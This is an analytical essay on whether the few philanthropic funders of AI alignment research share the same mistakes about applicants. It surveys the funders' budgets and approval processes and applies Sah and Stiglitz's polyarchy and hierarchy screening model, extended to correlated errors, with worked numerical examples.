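# Correlated evaluation errors when a few funders assess most AI alignment applicants

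## Who funds alignment research and how a funder can be wrong

Correlated evaluation errors are mistakes that several evaluators tend to make about the same candidates. For example, if loan officers at several banks all distrust the same kind of sound borrower, that borrower gains little by applying to more than one of them. The worry in AI alignment research is that a handful of philanthropic grantmakers control most of the grant money, and that if one of them misjudges a good researcher, the others will too.

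Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, without harmful side effects and with people still able to oversee them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* defines it in roughly this way. The work ranges from learning theory to experiments on existing models. Funders usually count it as part of "AI safety", which also includes policy, computer security and training programmes, and most of the sums below are for AI safety as a whole. Coefficient Giving is the biggest funder, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its technical safety grants at $157 million for 2025, less than half of its AI safety giving that year.

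### From application to grant

Applicants for this money include individuals (such as an engineer who wants living costs while moving into the field), new groups looking for a first year's budget, and established organisations with staff to pay. Coefficient's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for one established organisation, the technical laboratory Redwood Research. The training organisation BlueDot Impact, by contrast, makes "rapid grants" that average about $3,000.

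Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, makes grants in three ways, according to Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Staff respond to proposals, renew and enlarge earlier grants, or decide that an organisation should exist and look for a founder. Muehlhauser, who runs one of the AI teams there, writes that the balance has moved towards headhunting, and that the team closed a call for proposals to free up time for it. In each case, one grantmaker investigates and makes a recommendation. A typical grant then needs active approval from only one other person, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. A $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute took 12 days from first conversation to approval.

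The UK institute's Alignment Project works more like a research council. Its first round received more than 800 applications. Staff assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. The shortlisted applicants revised their plans and budgets with staff. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then judged the full proposals, and 60 received funding. BlueDot's rapid grants, by contrast, take about 15 minutes to apply for, and decisions take five days on average.

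### False negatives and false positives

A funder can be wrong by rejecting a good applicant or project (a false negative) or by funding a bad one (a false positive).

Coefficient Giving has acknowledged something close to a false negative on a large scale. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that staff had been slow to act on the view that better AI was making technical safety work more productive, and that they were now catching up. Meanwhile, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), a smaller multi-donor fund, had been paying for some of that work. Coefficient Giving's publication names no rejected applicant, so the admission is strictly about a category of work.

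One commenter on Muehlhauser's post gave Coefficient's old grant to OpenAI as an example of a false positive, calling it "fairly terrible" in hindsight. Others would dispute that. The verdict depends on what one believes OpenAI would have done without the money and how much harm or good it has done since.

False negatives are much harder to see than false positives. A funded project produces papers or visibly fails to, and the grant is often listed in a public database, so people can argue about whether it was a mistake. A rejected applicant takes another job, and the project never exists for anyone to inspect. MATS, now one of the main training programmes for alignment researchers, was some students' side project when Coefficient first gave it a grant, of $250,000, and its first cohort had five fellows. A sensible grantmaker could have said no, and nobody today would know that the rejection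 was a mistake.

A false negative usually comes to light when another funder supports the rejected project and it does well. If all the funders share the mistake, that check disappears, and their decisions will look sound to people in the field however many good applicants they have turned away.

A funder could reject many good projects. The Alignment Project turned away roughly 740 applications. If one in ten of those was good (a made-up rate, since nobody has measured it), it rejected about 74 good projects, more than it funded in that round.

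A good proposal can also fail without anyone misjudging it. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), the report of a general grants programme that funded 42 of 654 applications, says that many rejected applicants had great ideas. Some were turned down because the evaluators could not look deeply enough to feel comfortable, others because of conflicts of interest or a shortage of money. Muehlhauser gives similar reasons why groups that Coefficient rates highly still have gaps in their budgets. They may fall below its bar for additional funding, or staff may not have had time to assess them. In a $1 million round this year on grantmaking.ai, a new funding platform, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications and 33 were funded, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing. All of these rejections count as false negatives if the projects were good. A larger budget would help the endorsed projects that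 went unfunded, but not a good proposal that the reviewer thought was bad.

### The size of each funder

Manifund, itself a small funder, publishes the best public tally, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which it last updated on 1 November. Many entries are estimates.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Way in for applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder | $409m | $1,000m | Some open calls; mostly its own research |
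| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m | None |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors, with funds of its own | $60m | $200m | Occasional calls |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit interested in misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems | $30m | $100m | Email, mostly unanswered |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund focused on Europe and Asia | no figure | $100m | No unsolicited requests |
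| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grant rounds for the donor Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | $35m | $64m | Open |
| Lightcone Commons | Grant rounds for several donors, new in 2026 | $0 | $45m | Open |
| AISTOF | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps, with a staff of about one | $15m | $40m | No formal route |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation, mainly for academics | $10m | $20m | Calls, none open now |
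| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that makes small, fast grants | $0 | $11m | Open |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Berlin fund of the investor Jan Beckers | no figure | $10m | Open |
| Manifund | Public platform where regrantors, people with a budget from a donor, choose grants individually | $6m | $8m | Open |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, for early-stage work | $1.2m | $4m | Open |
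| **Listed total** | | **$566m** | **$1,852m** | |

Coefficient's share of the listed total falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026 because the other funders are increasing their giving faster, from a small base. Coefficient is still more than doubling its own giving, and it committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. According to the July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

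The percentages depend on which grants are counted. The $409 million is the sum of two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one of which, worth $85 million, belongs to a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Without that list, the 2025 share drops to 67%. The share is 69% if we instead use the $351 million that Coefficient says it committed that year to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. The public lists also omit some grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* attributes only about 86% of SFF's money that year to AI, but adjusting for this barely changes the total.

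The least certain figure for 2026 is the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million. The amount is Manifund's guess, and it would cover model safety, biological defence and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation had not published a list of grants by 1 November. Excluding the $250 million, Coefficient's share is 62%.

Some money is also counted twice because funders give to or through one another. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. The overlap most relevant to shared mistakes is that Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient, also supplied $29 million of the $63 million in SFF's main 2026 round. But SFF's evaluators still judged the applications, and that matters more than the source of the money when counting independent judgments.

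### Whether a few funders assess nearly everyone

*Find funding fast*, the announcement of grantmaking.ai, starts from the premise that a few large funds privately distribute most AI safety money. The concentration is clear in dollar terms, where Coefficient, Longview, SFF and Macroscopic account for 94% of the listed money in 2025.

Counting grants gives a different picture. Coefficient's public lists show 232 grants for 2025, compared with 144 projects funded through Manifund, 88 grants recommended by SFF, 27 by Schmidt Sciences and 20 by the Long-Term Future Fund. Coefficient therefore made 45% of the grants from funders with a count. (Its own count is probably low, since its CEO wrote in a letter that the technical safety team alone made more than 200 grants.) By 1 November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants, nearly all of them this year, while Coefficient's public lists showed 88 for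 2026. BlueDot's grants averaged about $7,000, while Coefficient's averaged about $1.8 million in 2025.

Whether the premise holds therefore depends on the applicant. For an organisation that needs $5 million a year, it is almost literally true that a few funders decide. BlueDot stops at $200,000 and Manifund at $500,000, the Transformative AI Fund rarely goes above $300,000, and SFF's average grant in its main 2026 round was about $550,000. That leaves Coefficient, Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis and perhaps OpenAI Foundation. Most of them also find their grantees through their own research, so they may never consider an organisation outside their networks. Its work would then go unfunded without appearing as a false negative in any funder's records.

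An individual who wants $50,000 has more options, since BlueDot, Manifund, the Transformative AI Fund, Lightcone Commons and GTR all take applications. Some of these options are recent, and some add less variety than they appear to. The Long-Term Future Fund used to make 100 to 200 grants a year, many of them to individuals, but it made only 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026. BlueDot's career grants now serve the applicants Coefficient used to handle through its own programme, which it handed over in September with a grant to support it.

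Government money widens the field further, mainly for people with institutional backing. The AI Security Institute reports that the first round of its Alignment Project was worth £27 million, with up to £1 million per project. Some of the project's backers are familiar names (Schmidt Sciences, AISTOF, OpenAI, Anthropic), but the institute chose the recipients through its own process, and the 60 funded projects include work in economics and cognitive science. The institute also has a Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 to academics and nonprofits. In the United States, DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers university teams awards of about $1.5 million. Companies pay for some outside work as well. Anthropic has run a fellowship for outside safety researchers, and Mercor, which sells AI training data, has set aside $5 million for research grants. None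 of these sources is large compared with Coefficient, but they may matter more than anything in the table to a university mathematician with an alignment idea.

### Donors enriched by Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026, and the sums now nominally set aside for charity are far larger than any described above. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reported the status of each commitment on 23 November. The company had put 5% of its shares, then worth about $74 billion, into a Public Benefit Fund, with no timetable for paying anything out. Employees had pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, which the company will match with roughly $53 billion more. The seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, but those pledges are not legally binding, and the founders have not decided when to give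 the money or to whom.

Very little of this money can be given away yet. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders face restrictions of up to a year. The gifts that Canelakes lists as already under way go to Bay Area charities, research on AI and jobs, a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits, and a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. None of these gifts funds alignment research. But one per cent of what employees have pledged would be $230 million, more than Longview expects to direct in all of 2026, so even a small share for alignment research would change the table.

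It is less clear whether the new donations would change who assesses applicants. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), an Associated Press report published by AsiaOne, names Coefficient as the organisation that looks best placed to handle them, and Muehlhauser writes that Coefficient already advises dozens of other AI safety funders. If the new donors also follow Coefficient's advice, its share of the money could fall sharply while its staff still assess many of the same applicants.

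## The Sah and Stiglitz model of one, two or several approvals

A second funder gives a rejected applicant another chance, whereas a second approver inside the same funder can reject an applicant the first one approved. In the 1980s, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the consequences of this difference. They were comparing market economies with centrally planned ones, but their model applies wherever people evaluate projects and sometimes misjudge them.

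*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) gives the shortest version of the model. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) is fuller, and its drafts from 1984 and 1985 spell out many of the assumptions.

### Projects and screens

Sah and Stiglitz start with a large pool of projects, of which a share α are good. Funding a good project brings a gain of x1, and funding a bad one brings a loss of x2. An unfunded project brings neither. With perfect information, an evaluator would fund all the good projects and nothing else.

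Real evaluators work from partial information, and Sah and Stiglitz model each one as a screen. Their May 1985 draft compares a screen to a black box that flashes a light to signal that a project is good. The light flashes with probability p1 for a good project and p2 for a bad one, so the chance of a false negative is 1 − p1 and the chance of a false positive is p2. They require p1 to be larger than p2, so that an approval is some evidence of quality.

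In the model, a screen passes on only its verdict. This assumption is extreme, since grantmakers write memos and talk to each other. Sah and Stiglitz defend it as a simplification, arguing that evaluators combine many impressions with their prior beliefs and can never convey all of that to a colleague.

With one screen, the expected value per applicant is the gain from the good projects it accepts minus the loss from the bad ones:

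αx1p1 − (1 − α)x2p2

### Two chances or two hurdles

In a polyarchy, any one screen's approval is enough. Suppose there are two screens and a project arrives at one of them at random. It gets through with probability p, where p stands for p1 if the project is good and p2 if it is bad. If the first screen rejects it, which happens with probability 1 − p, the project goes to the other screen and again has a chance p. The total chance of acceptance is

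p + (1 − p)p = p(2 − p)

In a hierarchy, the project needs both approvals. The first screen forwards it with probability p, and the second accepts what it receives with probability p, so the probability of approval is p².

Since p lies between 0 and 1, p² is smaller than p, and p(2 − p) is larger. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones than a hierarchy. The evaluators are equally skilled in both, so a polyarchy has fewer false negatives and a hierarchy has fewer false positives only because of how the verdicts combine.

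With two evaluators, an applicant is approved with probability p(2 − p) if either approval is enough and p² if both are required. The average of these is p, the approval probability with a single evaluator. The single evaluator's value per applicant is also halfway between the values under the two-evaluator rules. So unless all three values are equal, one of the two-evaluator rules does better than a single evaluator, before counting the cost of the extra reviews.

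### Projects on which the screens disagree

To see which arrangement does better, subtract the hierarchy's acceptance chance from the polyarchy's:

p(2 − p) − p² = 2p(1 − p)

This is how much likelier a project is to get funding in a polyarchy. For good projects the difference is worth αx1 × 2p1(1 − p1) per applicant, and for bad projects it costs (1 − α)x2 × 2p2(1 − p2). Dropping the 2 from both sides, a polyarchy does better when

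αx1p1(1 − p1) > (1 − α)x2p2(1 − p2)

Sah and Stiglitz interpret this condition by imagining that both screens look at every project. Either arrangement funds a project that both screens approve, and neither funds one that both reject, so the arrangements differ only over projects with one approval and one rejection. The chance of such a split is 2p(1 − p), because the approval can come from either screen. A polyarchy is therefore better exactly when the projects on which the two screens disagree are, on average, worth funding.

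The rule is simpler in the special case where αx1 equals (1 − α)x2, meaning that funding the whole pool would break even. A polyarchy then does better if p1 + p2 is less than 1, that is, if each screen is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one. A hierarchy does better if the reverse is true.

### A worked example

Suppose one applicant in five is good (α = 0.2), and gains and losses are in units of one grant. A bad project wastes its grant and does no other harm, so x2 = 1. A good project repays its grant and produces a further five grants' worth of value, so x1 = 5. Each screen accepts 60% of good projects and 20% of bad ones (p1 = 0.6, p2 = 0.2). These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured their equivalents for alignment funding.

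Here is what happens to 100 applicants, 20 good and 80 bad.

| Arrangement | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded | Reviews per applicant | Value per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 12 | 16 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Polyarchy of two | 16.8 | 28.8 | 1.72 | 0.552 |
| Hierarchy of two | 7.2 | 3.2 | 1.28 | 0.328 |

Adding a second funder cuts the false negatives from 8 to 3.2 but adds 12.8 bad grants. This is worthwhile here because a good project gains five times what a bad one loses. Requiring a second approval instead removes most of the bad grants but raises the false negatives to 12.8, nearly two thirds of the good applicants.

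The projects with split verdicts account for the whole gap between the polyarchy and the hierarchy. If both screens reviewed every project, they would disagree about 9.6 good projects and 25.6 bad ones per hundred applicants. Nearly three quarters of these disputed projects are bad, but funding all of them brings 48 in gains against 25.6 in losses. The net gain of 22.4 per hundred applicants, or 0.224 per applicant, is the difference between the polyarchy's 0.552 and the hierarchy's 0.328.

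The ranking flips once x2 passes 1.875, where all three arrangements are worth 0.30. For x2 to be that high, a bad grant would have to do damage worth nearly 90% of its cost, on top of wasting the money. That isn't far-fetched in a field where some people think certain grants made AI more dangerous. The ranking also flips if fewer than about 12% of applicants are good, or if each screen accepts more than 85% of the good ones. In either case the first funder rejects few good applicants, so there are few left for a second to fund. Accepting more bad applicants makes both the hierarchy and the polyarchy worse, but the polyarchy stays ahead for any p2 below p1.

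### Projects of every quality

Dividing projects into good and bad hides how the effect of choosing a polyarchy over a hierarchy varies between projects, which matters for research. In the longer paper, a screen accepts a project with probability p(x), where x is the project's value and can range from very negative to very positive. A polyarchy still raises each project's probability of acceptance by 2p(1 − p) compared with a hierarchy. This increase is largest, at 0.5, when a screen is as likely to accept the project as to reject it. It is 0.095 for a project that each screen accepts 95% of the time.

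If every competent funder recognises outstanding work, a second funder mostly helps applicants in the middle of the range, and the field loses little by having only one. Sah and Stiglitz get a related result for screens whose chance of accepting a project rises linearly with its value. Other things equal, a pool skewed by a few spectacular projects favours a hierarchy more than a symmetrical pool does, because the spectacular projects would mostly have been accepted anyway.

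This may not hold for new ideas. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, conjectured that evaluators are very likely to reject even very good projects when the projects are unfamiliar, because there are few past cases to compare them with and experts struggle to explain them to each other. When photocopying became feasible, almost all the major office equipment companies failed to see a market for it, though Xerox was an exception. Two economics journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's paper on pricing options, now one of the best-known papers in finance, before one of them reversed its decision.

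Suppose each screen independently has a 10% chance of approving an excellent but strange project. The project's chance of approval is then 19% in a polyarchy of two and 1% in a hierarchy of two. Both chances are low, but the first is 19 times the second. Cases like Xerox can't establish how common such projects are, because good ideas that every company rejected leave no record. They do suggest that p1 can be very low for the projects one would least like to lose.

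### Committees

A polyarchy needs one approval and a hierarchy needs all of them. Most real panels fall somewhere in between. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, study a committee of n members who all review every project and accept it if at least k approve. The chance of exactly j approvals is the binomial probability

C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. Adding this up from j = k to j = n gives the chance of acceptance.

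The best k follows from treating each verdict as evidence of whether a project is good. The example has one good applicant for every four bad ones, so the odds that a project is good start at 0.25. A project is worth funding if those odds are better than 1 to 5, or 0.2. The unscreened pool already passes that test, and funding everyone would yield an average of 0.2 per applicant, which screening is meant to improve on. An approval multiplies the odds by p1/p2, which is 3, and a rejection multiplies them by (1 − p1)/(1 − p2), which is one half.

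With one approval and one rejection, the odds are 0.25 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.375, so the project is worth funding. This is why the polyarchy of two performs best. A second rejection lowers the odds to 0.1875, just below the threshold for funding, so a committee of three should require two approvals. Sah gives the general rule that the best k is the smallest number of approvals at which the project's expected value is positive.

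| Approvals needed out of three | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Value per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 93.6% | 48.8% | 0.546 |
| Two | 64.8% | 10.4% | 0.565 |
| Three | 21.6% | 0.8% | 0.210 |

The top row also describes three separate funders with one decision-maker each. Its value is slightly below the 0.552 for two such funders, because the third approves too many bad projects that the other two rejected. More funders can therefore be worse than fewer, even when their judgments are fully independent and reviews are free.

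Majority voting is the best rule if the pool would break even and the two kinds of error are equally likely. If the pool is better, fewer approvals should be required. As the committee grows, the number of approvals required should also grow, but by less than one for each new member. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on the same question, concludes that organisations using a pure hierarchy or polyarchy have usually chosen a suboptimal rule.

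### Several hierarchies side by side

Funders with internal approvals are hierarchies, and several of them together form a polyarchy of hierarchies. If each funder needs n approvals and there are m funders, the chance that at least one of them accepts a project is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)^m

If three funders each require two internal approvals, each accepts a good project with probability 0.6² = 0.36 and rejects it with probability 0.64. All three reject it with probability 0.64³, or about 0.26, so the chance that at least one accepts it is about 74%. For a bad project, each funder accepts with probability 0.2² = 0.04, and the chance that at least one of the three accepts is 1 − 0.96³, or about 12%.

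A single screen accepts 60% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, so the combination accepts more of the good and fewer of the bad. Its value per applicant is 0.646, also well above that of the polyarchy of two. Sah and Stiglitz explain that combining the forms works because a hierarchy raises the proportion of good projects among those it accepts but rejects many good ones, and the other hierarchies then reassess what it rejected.

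If applicants approach the three funders in turn and stop when one accepts, the average applicant goes through about 3.4 reviews, twice as many as with two single-screen funders. In the example, the extra reviewing is worthwhile if a review costs less than about 5.5% of a grant, or about $385 for an average BlueDot grant of $7,000.

Sah and Stiglitz also point out that sequential decisions cause delays, which a committee avoids by voting simultaneously. Applicants can approach all three funders at once instead of in turn, but this raises the average number of reviews to 3.8.

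The arrangement can be repeated by treating the whole group of three funders as one screen, putting two such groups in series, and running three of those series side by side. The resulting organisation has 36 screens and accepts about 91% of good projects and 4% of bad ones. With enough layers the errors disappear, however poor the individual evaluators, as long as they do better than chance, so in this model only the cost of reviewing prevents perfect decisions.

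Pooling the votes would do better still. Six independent reviewers on one committee that requires three approvals would accept 82% of good projects and 10% of bad ones, compared with 74% and 12% when the same six people work in pairs at three funders. The committee uses more reviews, six per applicant, but it also makes fuller use of them. It would accept a project that one reviewer at each funder approved, while all three pairs would reject it. The case for separate funders therefore needs some reason beyond the number of reviewers to think that separate organisations judge more independently, or bring in reviewers whom a single committee would not.

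When acceptance is rare, three funders that each require two approvals can be less likely to fund a project than one reviewer deciding alone. This happens when each reviewer's chance of approving the project is below roughly 0.39. If each reviewer accepted just 30% of good projects, the three funders together would accept 25% of them. The UK institute's Alignment Project funded about 7% of its first-round applications, compared with 28% for the single screen in the example. Limited money explains some of that gap, so the 7% figure can't be used to calculate p1, but it is a reason not to assume that p1 is as high as 0.6 in practice.

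### Hierarchies and polyarchies among alignment funders

Sah remarks that an economy with very few venture capitalists is more hierarchical than one with many. That reasonably describes how hard it is to get money, but it shouldn't be carried over into the formulas, because a lone funder where one person decides is a single screen. Its applicants need only one approval, though they can't apply elsewhere if it rejects them. A field can therefore have too few funders without requiring too many approvals, or the reverse. In the example, the field loses 0.112 per applicant when it goes from two such funders to one, and another 0.112 when the remaining funder adds an internal approval.

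Coefficient Giving's formal process resembles a hierarchy. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, an investigator who likes a potential grantee usually asks senior staff to agree that the idea deserves a full investigation. If it still looks promising afterwards, the investigator's manager and senior leadership decide whether to approve it. An outside partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, then gives formal approval. If these were four independent screens with p1 = 0.6, only 13% of good projects would pass.

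Counting Coefficient's last approval stage as another screen would be a serious misreading, because over 99.5% of the grants that reach it receive the money. In most of the exceptions, the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. The stage's p1 and p2 are therefore both close to 1, and multiplying by them barely changes the overall probabilities of approval. Some of Coefficient's funds also regularly skip the first sign-off, and certain senior staff can make grants from a small pool of money without the standard approvals.

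The approvals in the middle may also be weaker than they look. In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, Toner described a "50/40/10 rule" that Coefficient had adopted by 2017. Senior staff had to understand and agree with at least half of each program officer's grantmaking. For up to 40% of it, they only had to be able to imagine agreeing if they knew more. The remaining 10% could fail both tests. Toner hoped that senior staff would eventually do little more than check a claim or two and ask an occasional question.

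An approver who defers like this adds little screening. Suppose an investigator has the usual p1 and p2, and the approver then passes 95% of the good projects and 90% of the bad ones that the investigator recommends. Together they accept 57% of good projects and 18% of bad ones, for a value of 0.426. That is close to the 0.44 of a single screen and far from the 0.328 of a true hierarchy. Toner's rule is nine years old, but Coefficient's more recent statement that a typical grant needs active approval from only one other person is consistent with it. Coefficient's process is probably better described as slightly more than one screen than as a hierarchy.

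Sah and Stiglitz argued that a decentralised hierarchy is equivalent to a polyarchy only if its managers firmly commit not to intervene. Managers with the right to intervene also acquire a duty to do so when something looks wrong, and they have to gather the information to do it. Sah and Stiglitz therefore thought it misleading to argue that a hierarchy can never do worse than a polyarchy because it can always decentralise itself. The same applies to a big funder that tries to get the benefits of several funders by letting several of its staff approve grants alone. Coefficient's discretionary pools come fairly close to the necessary commitment. But they give applicants a second chance only if someone whom one staff member has turned down can go to another, and having several investigators who each handle different applicants does not allow this.

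Other funders have been closer to committees. At the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a principal investigator scored each application from −5 to +5, and other fund managers could add scores. The fund approved a grant if the average passed a threshold, which varied between 2.0 and 2.9 over the years. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes nearly the same system at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, followed by due diligence. Averaging can approve a grant that a rule requiring two approvals would have stopped. For example, scores of +5 and +1 average 3.0, which passes a threshold of 2.9. Scores carry more information than the yes-or-no verdicts in the model, and they give more weight to a single enthusiast.

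The Survival and Flourishing Fund fits the model less well. In the process described in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the evaluators (six in the main track) each state how much they value further money to each applicant, rather than simply voting to accept or reject it. Software then uses those statements to simulate different ways of dividing the funder's money among the applicants.

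Several funders together form a polyarchy, but only for applicants who can reach more than one of them. Koh (1994) extends the two-screen model to any number of screens in *Fallibility and Sequential Decision-Making*, and gives submission to academic journals as an example. An author whose paper is rejected by one journal can send it to the next. An alignment organisation can't do that with a funder that takes no applications. If a group needs $5 million a year and only two of the five funders large enough to help will consider it, it faces a polyarchy of two.

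### The assumptions behind the formulas

The formulas use the same p1 and p2 for every screen and every arrangement. Actual funders differ in skill, and they may become stricter when they know that others have already rejected some of their applicants. Sah and Stiglitz also hold the pool of projects fixed, though they recognise that what people propose depends on the odds of approval they expect.

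Sah and Stiglitz also assume, in a footnote to the May 1985 draft, that one project's value doesn't depend on which others go ahead and that there is no limit on the number of projects. The second assumption fits grantmaking especially poorly. In the example, the polyarchy makes 45.6 grants per hundred applicants and the hierarchy makes 10.4, but the hierarchy's grants are worth more on average, at 3.15 each compared with 1.21. If there were money for only ten grants, the hierarchy would be the better choice at these acceptance rates. When Sah and Stiglitz consider a fixed number of projects, they have each arrangement adjust its standards until it accepts that number, and the better arrangement is then the one that accepts more of the good projects. The figure of 0.552 therefore applies when funders can pay for every project they approve.

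The model's most important assumption is that the screens err independently. Among projects of the same true quality, the first screen's decision must not affect the chance that the second approves. Good applicants whom the first funder rejected must therefore do as well at the second funder as good applicants in general. Across all projects, the two funders' decisions are still correlated because both screens respond to quality. In the example, the second screen approves 37% of the projects that the first approved and only 24% of those it rejected. Each screen rejects 40% of good projects, so if their errors are independent, the polyarchy's two screens both reject a good project 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). If the second funder instead rejected exactly the applicants the first had rejected, both would reject 40% of good projects, and having two funders would be no better than having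 one.

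## What changes when funders make the same mistakes

Real funders' errors presumably fall somewhere between fully independent and identical. Sah and Stiglitz covered only the independent case, so the results below for correlated funders extend their model, except where another source is named. The numbers for applicants and screens are still invented.

### Two funders with correlated errors

The error correlation, ρ, measures how far two screens' decisions coincide beyond chance among projects of the same true quality. One way to picture it is that the second funder copies the first funder's verdict on a share ρ of projects and judges the rest independently. A project that the first funder turned down can then succeed only if the second funder judges it afresh, so its chance there is (1 − ρ)p instead of p. Since the first funder turns down a share 1 − p, the chance that at least one of the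 two accepts is

p + (1 − ρ)p(1 − p)

This holds even if the funders don't copy each other. Any two screens with the same p and a correlation of ρ both reject a project with probability (1 − p)² + ρp(1 − p), which leads to the same formula.

Medical statisticians have used an equivalent formula for decades. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) calls this arrangement the "OR rule", where a patient counts as positive if either of two tests is positive. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an infection in sheep, writes the formula's last term as a covariance, which here equals ρp(1 − p).

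In the running example, each screen accepts 60% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. The results below are for two funders and 100 applicants, with the same ρ for both kinds of project.

| Error correlation | Good applicants both reject | Good projects funded (of 20) | Bad projects funded (of 80) | Value per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 16.8 | 28.8 | 0.552 |
| 0.25 | 22% | 15.6 | 25.6 | 0.524 |
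| 0.5 | 28% | 14.4 | 22.4 | 0.496 |
| 0.75 | 34% | 13.2 | 19.2 | 0.468 |
| 1 | 40% | 12 | 16 | 0.440 |

One funder alone is worth 0.44 per applicant, so an independent second funder adds 0.112, and a correlated one adds 0.112 × (1 − ρ). The factor 1 − ρ applies to both the good and the bad grants that the second funder adds. At a correlation of 0.5, the second funder finds 2.4 good projects that the first missed, instead of 4.8, but it also makes only 6.4 extra bad grants instead of 12.8. People who worry about funders thinking alike tend to overlook this reduction in bad grants. The second funder still has to read the 72 applications that the first turned down, so the same amount of reviewing adds half as much value as it would if the funders were independent.

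Correlation weakens a hierarchy in the same way. A project now gets both approvals with probability p² + ρp(1 − p), so at a correlation of 0.5 two approvals let through 12% of bad projects instead of 4%. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) use a version of the Sah and Stiglitz model to prove, for any number of screens, that rising correlation makes a hierarchy accept more bad projects and a polyarchy rescue fewer good ones. When correlation is nearly perfect, every voting rule gives the same result as a single screen. Their ρ is the correlation between the scores underlying the decisions, which is larger than the correlation between the decisions themselves. For screens that accept half of all projects, a ρ of 0.5 in their model corresponds to a ρ of one third here.

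### When the correlation is higher for good projects than for bad ones

So far correlation has made a second funder less useful but never harmful. That changes if funders agree more about one kind of project than about the other. Write ρ1 for the correlation among good projects and ρ2 for the correlation among bad ones. A second funder then helps only if

αx1p1(1 − p1)(1 − ρ1) > (1 − α)x2p2(1 − p2)(1 − ρ2)

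In the example, this condition becomes 0.24(1 − ρ1) > 0.128(1 − ρ2). If funders' errors about bad projects are independent, a second funder does harm once ρ1 passes about 0.47, because it then mostly repeats the first funder's false negatives while adding new false positives. The ranking from the independent case is reversed when ρ1 = 0.6 and ρ2 = 0.1. Two funders are then worth 0.421 per applicant, less than one funder alone, and a hierarchy of two is worth 0.459.

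If we swap the two correlations, the second funder adds 0.165, more than an independent one would. Funders who all overrate the same bad projects waste less money in total than funders who each overrate different ones.

Either pattern could occur in alignment funding. Good but unfamiliar research might put off every funder for the same reason, while bad projects get through because one grantmaker knows the applicant. That would make ρ1 higher. A fashionable but hopeless research agenda that appeals to every funder would make ρ2 higher. Nobody has measured which pattern is more common.

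A small medical study gives a real example of the first pattern. Fanshawe and colleagues looked at patients in Oxford who took a test for blood in the stool twice, to see whether the second test found bowel cancers that the first had missed. The first test detected nine of the ten cancers. If the errors had been independent, two tests together should have detected 99%. But the second test missed the same patient, and it flagged another 48 people who did not have cancer. The correlation was 0.67 among patients with cancer and 0.48 among those without. The first figure is very uncertain because it is based on only ten cancers, but the reason for the correlation may be that a tumour that sheds no blood will go undetected however often the patient takes the test. If two funders had these correlations, the second would add just 0.013 per applicant in the example, and the cost of reviewing could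 easily exceed that.

Li and Hai point out that a high ρ2 can also make unanimous approval weaker evidence of quality than a split vote. This can happen when screens often share errors about bad projects but seldom about good ones, because unanimous approval then suggests that they have all made the same error.

### Agreement between accurate funders

Two funders can make the same decisions without making the same mistakes. If both judged every applicant correctly, they would fund and reject the same people, and nobody would want them to disagree more.

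Two accurate funders' decisions can be highly correlated even when their errors are independent. If each accepts 95% of good projects and 5% of bad ones, with independent errors, their decisions across the whole applicant pool have a correlation of 0.73. The decisions of the two mediocre funders from the example, with an error correlation of 0.5, have a correlation of only 0.56. Yet only one good applicant in 400 is rejected by both accurate funders, while more than one in four is rejected by both mediocre funders. Someone who compared only the two pairs' lists of grants would therefore wrongly conclude that the accurate pair was the one with the groupthink problem.

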